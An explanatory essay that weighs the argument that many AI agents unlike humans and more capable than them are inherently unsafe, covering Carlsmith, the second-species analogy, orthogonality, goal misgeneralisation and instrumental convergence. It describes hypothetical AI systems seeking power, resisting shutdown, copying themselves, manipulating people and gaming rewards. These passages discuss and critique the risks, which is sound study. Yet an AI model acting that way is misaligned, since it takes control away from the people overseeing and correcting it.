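# Is it inherently unsafe to build many minds unlike ours and more capable than us?

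## What the argument says and what its terms mean

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it is inherently dangerous to build many minds that think differently from humans and do important things better than humans. They think even competent builders with good intentions would be taking a grave risk. Most of them also worry, separately, about malicious people getting hold of the technology. The argument is part of a wider debate about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

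The minds in question are AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions over many steps to pursue goals, rather than only answering questions. For example, a program that finds a flight, pays for it and rebooks when the airline cancels is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to book the flight is not. The argument is that if people fill the world with agents that are unlike them and more capable than them, people will probably stop deciding what happens in it.

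### The premises

At slightly greater length, the argument runs:

1. People will build many AI agents.
2. These agents will differ from humans in how they think and in what they pursue.
3. They will outperform humans at the tasks that confer power.
4. Therefore humans will probably lose control of what happens.

The conclusion does not follow unless something links superior ability to control. Companies are more competent than individual people, yet people have mostly avoided being at their mercy. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by the research group AI Impacts, includes this comparison as a counterargument, but it also offers several possible links. People might build agents whose goals don't fit human welfare and that are competent enough to get their way. The second species argument holds that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so a more able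 artificial "species" would dominate humans. People might also hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, events might move too fast for human choices to matter, or competition might push everyone towards results that nobody wants. AI Impacts warns that these arguments often use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

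The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out one version of the missing link in full. By 2070, he supposes, it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems, and there are strong incentives to do so. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. Some of the deployed systems then do seek power, with effects on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe. (He put the whole chain at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.)

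Carlsmith's argument relies less on the strangeness and number of the minds than the four-line version does. Strangeness matters only where it produces faulty objectives, and the number of minds matters only because many failures may add up. So a reader can reject the idea that alien or numerous minds are dangerous in themselves and still need to answer Carlsmith's argument.

### "Many", "different" and "more capable"

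"Many" can mean many copies of one model or many varieties of model. Developers train a model once and can then run many copies from the same weights, the numbers set by training. Varieties have different makers and different training. Copies may all share a single flaw, whereas varieties may have different flaws and conflict with one another. Copies are already plentiful. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each researcher now runs agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

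"Different" is the most ambiguous of the three words, because it can refer to an agent's origin, its workings or its goals. AI agents differ from humans in origin, since evolution produced people, whereas developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting an initially random system towards the behaviour they want. Their workings differ too, at least in the hardware, as a brain has to fit inside a skull and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. We can't infer an agent's goals from either difference. An agent that computes very differently from us might have exactly the goals its makers intended, and a human tyrant has dangerous goals despite having an ordinary human brain. The danger lies mainly in the goals, so a separate argument is needed to show that strange workings lead to strange goals. Much of that argument rests on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality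 thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as survival and gaining resources.

Carlsmith restricts "more capable" to tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at such tasks. It doesn't have to be better than people at everything, and being better only at arithmetic, as calculators are, isn't enough. Carlsmith concedes that the standard is imprecise, since the tasks that bring power change as technology and society change.

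He adds two conditions that the word "capable" tends to leave out. The system must make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model must be good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, meets the first condition but not the second, because it models only the Go board. A system that meets both could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

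The last term, "lose control", refers to disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Disempowerment may happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power by force, deception or both, or it may happen without one. Alignment or control could prevent it. An AI system is aligned if its goals are the ones its makers or users intend. Control is people's ability to limit, correct or stop a system, whether or not it is aligned. The simplest takeover scenario requires both alignment and control to fail.

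### "Playing with fire"

The worry is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said he expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and at some stage to take control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

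Carlsmith states the modern version in one sentence: "Building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire." He offers this as background to his argument rather than as a proof, and he says it would apply in similar ways to new biological agents. The reason for caution is that intelligent agency has already transformed the planet once, through humans, and nobody knows how well people could direct much more of it.

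His more original contribution is a distinction between passive and active dangers. A plane crash or nuclear meltdown may do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to remove, yet, as he puts it, "it isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". A capable agent that seeks power, and whose objectives conflict with those of the people around it, would work against their attempts to correct it. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail, studying the failure and repairing the design, a method that depends on the failed system not resisting correction. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to the active kind because they are good at spreading, but they cannot understand a containment plan and look for flaws in it.

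But this contrast holds only if capable agents would seek power, which the fire metaphor can't show. An AI system that causes harm without seeking power can do no more damage than its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain that sort of harm before it reached an existential scale.

### Three readings of "inherently unsafe"

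People who agree that building such agents is "inherently unsafe" may be agreeing to quite different things.

Taken strictly, "inherently unsafe" means that no method of training, testing or confinement could ever make building such minds safe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closest to this reading when he argues that people could not fully control an intelligence greater than their own. This position is hard to defend because it has to rule out techniques that nobody has invented yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a narrower claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, despite its title. Their prediction concerns systems built with anything like present techniques and understanding, which leaves open that some later generation might build them safely.

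The more common reading is "unsafe by default", meaning that things go badly unless strong precautions succeed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an "inherent difficulty" in controlling agents far more intelligent than humans, but calls the risks "serious but not insurmountable". Carlsmith also fits this reading, since he stresses that people, unlike the ancestors of other species, can steer the process that produces the new agents. People who share this reading can still disagree enormously about the odds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), he discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors. He expects a rapid version to go "quite poorly" and probably to kill everyone, though he allows that it might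 go well and that the companies could choose to stop.

On the remaining reading, the agents are unsafe enough that the burden of proof falls on the builder, who must show that they are safe first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued for a rule of this kind and compares it with what regulators demand of medicines and nuclear power stations. Someone can accept the rule while thinking catastrophe unlikely, because even a 5% chance of catastrophe would be far too high for a reactor. This reading also needs less evidence than the others, because a critic only has to show that nobody can yet prove the agents will stay under control.

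The distinction affects how we should interpret evidence. One superhuman agent that people had demonstrably made safe would refute the strict reading but not the default reading. It would also provide the evidence that the burden-of-proof reading requires.

### Misuse and accidents

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks into four groups by their source. Malicious use is intentional. For example, a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, might use AI to design something worse. Organisational risks are accidental, like the Chernobyl and Challenger space shuttle disasters. The risk from an AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or cede decisions to them. The risk from rogue AIs is internal, meaning that it comes from the AI system itself.

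The argument about building many minds unlike ours and more capable than us concerns the rogue systems and part of the race. It would still apply if there were no terrorists and every laboratory had an excellent safety record. An AI system that obeys its user perfectly falls outside the argument, though it would be a serious danger in the hands of a mass murderer. In practice the groups overlap, since a laboratory accident could release an agent with bad goals, and a race makes such accidents more likely. But the remedies differ. For example, restricting access to dangerous models helps against terrorists but does little about a model whose own goals are the problem.

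### How far AI outperforms humans in late 2026

The premise that AI agents outperform humans is already partly true, most clearly in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in both. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). New models still arrive quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The newer model scores 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, by OpenAI's own figures as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

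The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon estimated by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, but they have become hard to estimate precisely. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could show its upper limit. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the tasks are all software tasks and that success half the time is a low bar. Both objections are fair, and both are reasons not to treat the time horizon as a measure of general ability.

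METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real office tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

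AI research deserves the closest look because an AI system that can improve AI can also raise its successors' other abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how coding agents perform on the company's research. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may only reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

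Using the same kind of data, the energy writer and technologist Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with 80% success. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply that they could handle tasks more than thirty times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this, but the rest of the gap is still large. His figures are consistent with OpenAI's, because an agent can finish nearly half of the three-hour jobs and still be too unreliable to do a half-hour job unsupervised.

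METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The AI mainly assisted researchers, who stayed in charge, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

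So humans still supply most of the direction and agents do a fast-growing share of the work, but these roles are starting to overlap. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

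## The argument from human dominance over other species

People who argue that more capable minds would take control usually point to what humans have done to other animals. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow" (quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book). He asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

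The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, he wrote, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas. In a talk the next year, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he used chimpanzees to answer people who say we could just switch a dangerous machine off. Pound for pound, he said, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, and chimpanzees had good reasons to switch humanity off. They never managed it, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He argued that a superintelligent machine would do that much better than we do.

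### From gorillas to machines

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) breaks the reasoning into roughly these steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" with superior cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
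3. AI will be such a species.

Most of the difficulty is in the inference from human dominance over other species to a future ruined by machines. Even if intelligence gave humans control over gorillas, it might not give machines control over humans, because our situation differs from that of gorillas. And losing control would ruin the future only if the machines wanted something we would hate.

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo tries to fill these gaps and gives the clearest statement of the argument. He makes four claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI): people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will gain control of humanity's future. He says only that there is a significant chance that all four will prove true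 if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

Ngo is most confident that people will build such systems, and next most confident that agents with conflicting goals would gain control. He is less sure that their goals would conflict with ours, and least sure that the systems would pursue large-scale goals at all. The comparison with animals helps least with these last two claims, which are about motivation. He notes that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence.

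*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, by an AI researcher, takes this point further. It accepts that intelligence is the main reason for human dominance, but argues that natural selection gave humans an incentive to dominate that AI systems may lack, so the remaining steps are "vibe-based". I. J. Good's docile machine would be highly intelligent without the drive to dominate. If instrumental convergence is true, AI systems would have a reason to seek power even without natural selection, but the example of humans and gorillas can't establish that it is true.

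In his 2024 essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith condenses the argument to the claim that advanced AI systems would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth, and that this is scary. He calls the argument "very far from airtight" and uses it as an intuition pump, a vivid comparison that prompts a judgement without proving it. He also concedes that humans, unlike chimpanzees, get to build the more powerful species.

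### The large mammals

The best evidence for the historical premise is the disappearance of large mammals. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) counts 177 species weighing at least 10 kg that died out worldwide or on a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. South America lost 62 of them, North America 43, Asia 38, Australasia 26, Europe 19 and Africa 18, with some species counted on more than one continent. The biggest animals fared worst. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 plant-eating species weighing a tonne or more survived. The losses included giant ground sloths and several kinds of elephant and rhinoceros.

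These extinctions overlapped with large swings in climate, so Sandom and colleagues tested whether humans or climate better explained them. They divided the world into 229 regions and tried to predict what share of its large mammals each region had lost. Changes in temperature and rainfall since the coldest part of the last ice age predicted the losses poorly. Sorting the regions into three groups predicted them much better: those where humans and their close relatives evolved, those that earlier human species had reached, and those where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. Climate had at most a weak effect, and only in Eurasia.

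Other researchers have given climate a larger role. An earlier review by Barnosky and colleagues blamed humans in Australia and North America but climate in Europe. Nogués-Bravo and colleagues then found patterns consistent with a role for climate in Africa, Eurasia and North America, but not in South America, where the climate changed least and the losses were worst. Svenning and colleagues find little support for any major influence of climate, but acknowledge that the topic remains controversial. Jens-Christian Svenning also worked on the 2014 study, so the review is not an independent check on it. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* adds support to the review's conclusion. It analysed 659 fossil ages and found no link between the extinctions and aridity. The large animals had disappeared across the continent about 13,500 years after people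 arrived.

I think it's fair to say that humans were probably the main cause, and that their intelligence was part of the reason, as people hunted animals much bigger than themselves with weapons and planning. But intelligence can't explain the differences between continents. African animals lived alongside equally intelligent people and lost fewer species, perhaps because they had evolved together with human hunters, whereas American and Australian animals had never met any. (Earlier extinctions or human diseases might also explain Africa's lighter losses.)

 

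The brown tree snake reached Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had no defences against it. Cases like this suggest that unfamiliar agents can be dangerous for reasons other than intelligence. The Australian figure of 13,500 years, about 500 human generations, also suggests that nobody planned the extinctions there. Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can eventually drive them to extinction. Humans could have destroyed these species just by hunting for food.

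### Neanderthals and conquistadors

Neanderthals are a closer comparison because they were intelligent too. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. But nobody has shown that modern humans were more intelligent. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, controlled fire and made sophisticated tools. Small, inbred populations, a changing climate and disease may all have contributed to their extinction.

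Neanderthals did not vanish completely. Most people with ancestry outside Africa get 1 to 2% of their DNA from them, because the two groups interbred. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed something similar for humans and machines in a 2017 passage that AI Impacts quotes. He argued that a "merge" is probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. If that merger went the way the Neanderthals' did, humans might make up only a very small part of the result.

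Conquests show how a small group can overcome a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although the emperor had thousands of soldiers nearby. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had steel, guns and horses, and smallpox killed huge numbers of their opponents. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs, and Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war.

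So the conquests are good evidence that better technology and strategy can win, though they give little reason to think that cleverer brains do. That is still worrying, because superhuman AI would by definition be better than people at engineering and strategy, and it too might find human allies. But successful conquests are more famous than failed ones. Norse settlers with iron weapons reached North America around the year 1000 but soon left, and the Mapuche of Chile held off the Spanish for more than two centuries.

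### Elephants, moths and culture

If intelligence generally led to dominance, we would expect more intelligent species to dominate less intelligent ones among other animals too. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense. Chimpanzees are also more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees.

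A defender can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above a threshold, when a species can invent weapons and farming and keep improving them. Elephants and chimpanzees are below it, so their example is little evidence either way. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the argument, because we have only seen one species cross the threshold while the others stayed below it, never a species far above it meeting another that is also above it. Humans could study AI systems in advance, pass laws about them or cut off their electricity, and gorillas could do none of this to humans.

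Carlsmith's restriction to tasks that bring power excludes calculators, another counterexample from AI Impacts, but it also makes the claim less informative. Agents who are better at everything that brings power would unsurprisingly be able to get power, but it doesn't follow that they would try.

A more serious problem is that human power may come from culture rather than from individual brains. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time people were scarce and lived by foraging. Their brains changed much less than their power did. In Amara's transcript, Bostrom scales the Earth's age to one year, which makes humans ten minutes old and industry two seconds old. A clever person without the right culture can be helpless. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in 1861 in a part of inland Australia where the Yandruwandha people knew how to live.

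Bostrom replies that technology is only the immediate cause of human power and that the brain is the ultimate cause. He compares the physicist Ed Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo who learned 200 symbols. He argues that the differences between their brains can't be very complicated, because the brains are basically similar and only 250,000 generations separate the two from their common ancestor. Yet everything humans have achieved, he says, depends on those differences. Elsewhere, he also credits the brain with complex social organisation and the accumulation of knowledge.

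He is right that chimpanzees can't build a civilisation by being more sociable. But if accumulated culture explains much of human dominance, a single brilliant machine might still lose to eight billion people with their tools and institutions. Many machines could accumulate culture too, since AI systems already learn from what humans have written and copies could pass discoveries on to one another. Ngo expects replication and cultural learning among AI systems to be important on the way to superintelligence. The objection from culture is therefore more reassuring about one superhuman agent than about many.

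### Species that live alongside each other

Most species that humans encounter still exist. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, probably because both animals benefit. Humans and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. An AI system with strange goals might likewise trade with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier for the system to avoid people as well as to wipe them out.

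The comparison between humans and plankton is weak because we occupy a large part of the planet, use a lot of its resources and could interfere with an AI system's plans. The species that suffered most from humans were also large and conspicuous. Svenning and colleagues report an extinction rate of 81% among the heaviest plant-eaters but very few extinctions among mammals of 1 to 9 kg.

A weaker species can also survive on terms it would never choose. The Indian aurochs, a wild ox, now survives only as domestic cattle. Cattle are plentiful, but they decide nothing about their future. Humans in that position would be disempowered even if they were numerous and well fed.

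But a dominant species can become kinder, so its power doesn't always lead to destruction. Since the early 1960s, Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% and its bison population by more than 16,000%, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance among people. The wolves' recovery still depends on human goodwill, however, which is Russell's point about gorillas.

Strong countries often leave weak ones alone. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. But its neighbours are run by humans, who have reasons to respect its independence, such as trade and the likely reaction of other countries. The example is comforting only if similar reasons would apply to AI systems.

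Carlsmith wishes people could meet a new kind of mind with more wonder and less fear. He describes the filmmaker Craig Foster, who befriended an octopus, and Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska before one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Both men approached the animals with affection, but Foster had little to fear from an octopus.

### Hinton's mother and baby

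Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks led to today's AI, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

Geoffrey Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He argued that trying to keep such agents submissive won't work, because they could manipulate us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He thinks developers should instead give them "maternal instincts", so that they care about people even after becoming more powerful, but he admitted that he doesn't know how to do this technically (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). In an interview that December,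 he said that a caring AI system wouldn't remove its own instincts even if it could rewrite its code, just as most mothers wouldn't switch theirs off because they know it would harm the child (Zhao, 2025).

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, called Hinton's framing of the problem wrong. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Egan reports that Emmett Shear, who runs an alignment company, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AI. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a mother's care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie, which describes his criticism, adds that simulated care might not last when incentives change, and that "maternal instinct" is itself a doubtful concept.

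Thagard's objection isn't decisive, since evolution used hormones to produce care, but that doesn't show that nothing else could. Li's objection is harder to answer. A baby can get its mother to feed and comfort it, but it can't decide where the family lives or how anyone spends the money. If AI systems treated us the same way, we might be safe and happy, but we would still be disempowered, and unlike babies, we might never outgrow it. Hinton seems willing to accept this. Zhao reports that Hinton said companies would probably resist his idea because it overturns the assumption that humans must always stay in control.

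Some parasitic fungi provide another example besides Hinton's. They have no brain, yet they steer the ants they infect to places where the fungus can spread. Simple organisms have evolved several ways to control cleverer ones, though over a very long time.

### A reason for caution or a probability

Some forecasters use how other species have fared under human dominance as a base rate for AI catastrophe. That rate depends almost entirely on which species they count. About four in five of the heaviest plant-eating species went extinct, but hardly any small mammals did, and humans have had no noticeable effect on many other species. The cases also aren't independent, because humans were the dominant species in all of them. No one can say which group humans would belong to without knowing what the AI systems would want and how much we would obstruct them.

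Human dominance over other species shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one without a war and without anyone wishing it harm. This is a reason to be careful and to put the burden of proof on the people building more capable minds, but it doesn't show that such minds can't be built safely.

Ngo separates how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it. He borrows Russell's analogy of a message from space announcing that aliens will land on Earth within the next century. The message might be false and the aliens might be friendly, but it would still make sense to put a lot of effort into preparing. But Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is far below 1%, because an estimate that low would probably mean that the concepts and arguments were confused and needed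 sorting out first.

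## The argument from unfamiliar goals

More capable machines might treat humans as humans treated the giant ground sloth or as humans treat plankton, depending on what the machines want. The argument from unfamiliar goals has three steps: AI agents will have goals that differ from ours, the difference will be large, and it will lead to conflict. Hardly anyone denies that the goals will differ at least slightly, because even two people never want exactly the same things. The disagreement is mostly about the other two steps.

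### The range of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested that researchers explore the whole space of possible minds instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without. In 2008 Yudkowsky used a similar picture as a warning. He imagined a map on which a tiny circle holds every human, a slightly larger one holds all life on Earth, and the rest holds all other possible minds. Gallow quotes this passage in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), along with Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody may assume a new mind will be like a human one.

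But we can't infer what the next mind will be like from how many kinds of mind are possible. Almost every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, yet almost every book in a library makes sense, because nobody writes books by choosing letters at random. Developers don't choose minds at random either. The variety of possible minds is mainly a reason not to assume that anything clever enough to run a company or cure a disease would also want roughly what decent people want.

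Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in a 2012 paper, challenges the same assumption by separating intelligence from final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. He saw no contradiction in a superintelligent system whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant would object that a fully rational being recognises what is right and acts on it. But Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If moral insight requires more than these skills, a machine could lack it and still plan better than anyone.

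This makes the thesis hard to refute but also modest, because it concerns which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom himself wrote that we could predict a system's goals if its designers had succeeded in giving it particular ones. Gallow mentions two further doubts but sets them aside for the sake of argument. The first is that a machine might play chess, manage money and direct air traffic without wanting anything. The second is that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the countless alternatives.

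### How training leaves goals open

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by saying that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers don't write goals into a modern system, and training scores only its behaviour. Two systems that behave identically during training get the same score, even if they have different goals.

In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same score throughout training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a similar agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers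 call this failure goal misgeneralisation. A different failure occurs when the reward is wrong. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head.

In an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model. The model's reply was that it wouldn't do this, because the point of curing cancer is to reduce suffering. He concludes that such failures belong to systems given goals as crude formulas, whereas a language model understands what people mean by a request.

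That is a good answer to Russell's example but only a partial answer to the general worry. A swindler understands honesty, so understanding a value doesn't guarantee holding it, and what a model says in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Thorstad also argues that broader training leaves less room for goals to misgeneralise. The coin experiment partly supports him: when the coin was placed at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. But the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to separate. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that training will always leave out the situation in which an AI system really could overpower its makers, and that situation can't be rerun if it goes badly.

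### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as evidence that the difference will be large. Natural selection favored only traits that helped pass on genes, but it produced people who want sex, sweet food and the company of their children, and who did not know genes existed until very recently. These desires led to reproduction in the environment where they evolved. Then people invented contraception, which allows sex without babies, and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training a mind to achieve one thing can easily make it want another. The mismatch may not show until the mind has new options, and nobody can predict the details. An AI system with new options might satisfy its desires in ways that do not involve people.

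*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to the book, argues that the book's case is more an extended metaphor than an argument, with no clear premises and no theory that data could refute. This criticism is fair to the prediction that everyone will die, which nobody can test safely, but less fair to the underlying claim, because the coin experiment tested a small version of it.

Some critics make the more specific objection that AI training works differently from evolution. Evolution selected genes, the genes built brains with some crude drives, and each brain then learned most of what it knew during a single lifetime. Early humans could not have wanted to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Developers, by contrast, directly adjust the network that does the thinking, and by the later stages of training that network has already learned concepts such as honesty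 and consent from human writing. Developers can also inspect the result and change course, which makes them more like dog breeders than like natural selection. Dog breeders have produced animals that mostly like us, though they have also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

Defenders of the comparison reply that the main point holds despite these differences, because in both cases a process shaped a mind by scoring results, without any direct check on its goals. Yudkowsky has argued that a system trained on human writing can learn to predict people without becoming like them, much as an actor can play a drunk while staying sober.

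The human case proves that selection for one result can produce a capable mind with other goals. But we can't infer from a single case how often this happens or how wide the gap usually is. Even in humans the gap isn't total, since most adults still have children. That is limited comfort, because birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to keep the population steady without immigration, and few people would be troubled by departing from what natural selection favored. We would be right to worry if AI systems followed our wishes that loosely.

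### Instrumental convergence

Many researchers think an agent that only wanted to count sand could be dangerous, mainly because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would share many subgoals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. It would resist being switched off, try to acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines, because all of these would help it play more and better chess. Bostrom's list of shared subgoals includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. In *Superintelligence* he pointed out that a system that only wanted to calculate the digits of π could use unlimited resources and would have reason to remove threats. Humans might be threats, and they are made of matter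 it could use.

Gallow and Thorstad both object that Bostrom's definition treats two claims as one. The first is that more money or power would help with most goals, and the second is that agents will therefore pursue them. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. If someone sends a machine to fetch milk as soon as possible, stopping to invent new technology would only delay the milk. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the case for catastrophe requires a third, much stronger claim, which is that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

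Gallow argues that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis has no basis for guessing what a strange mind doesn't want, so they can't assume that a superintelligent system would see too few drawbacks in acquiring resources to hold back.

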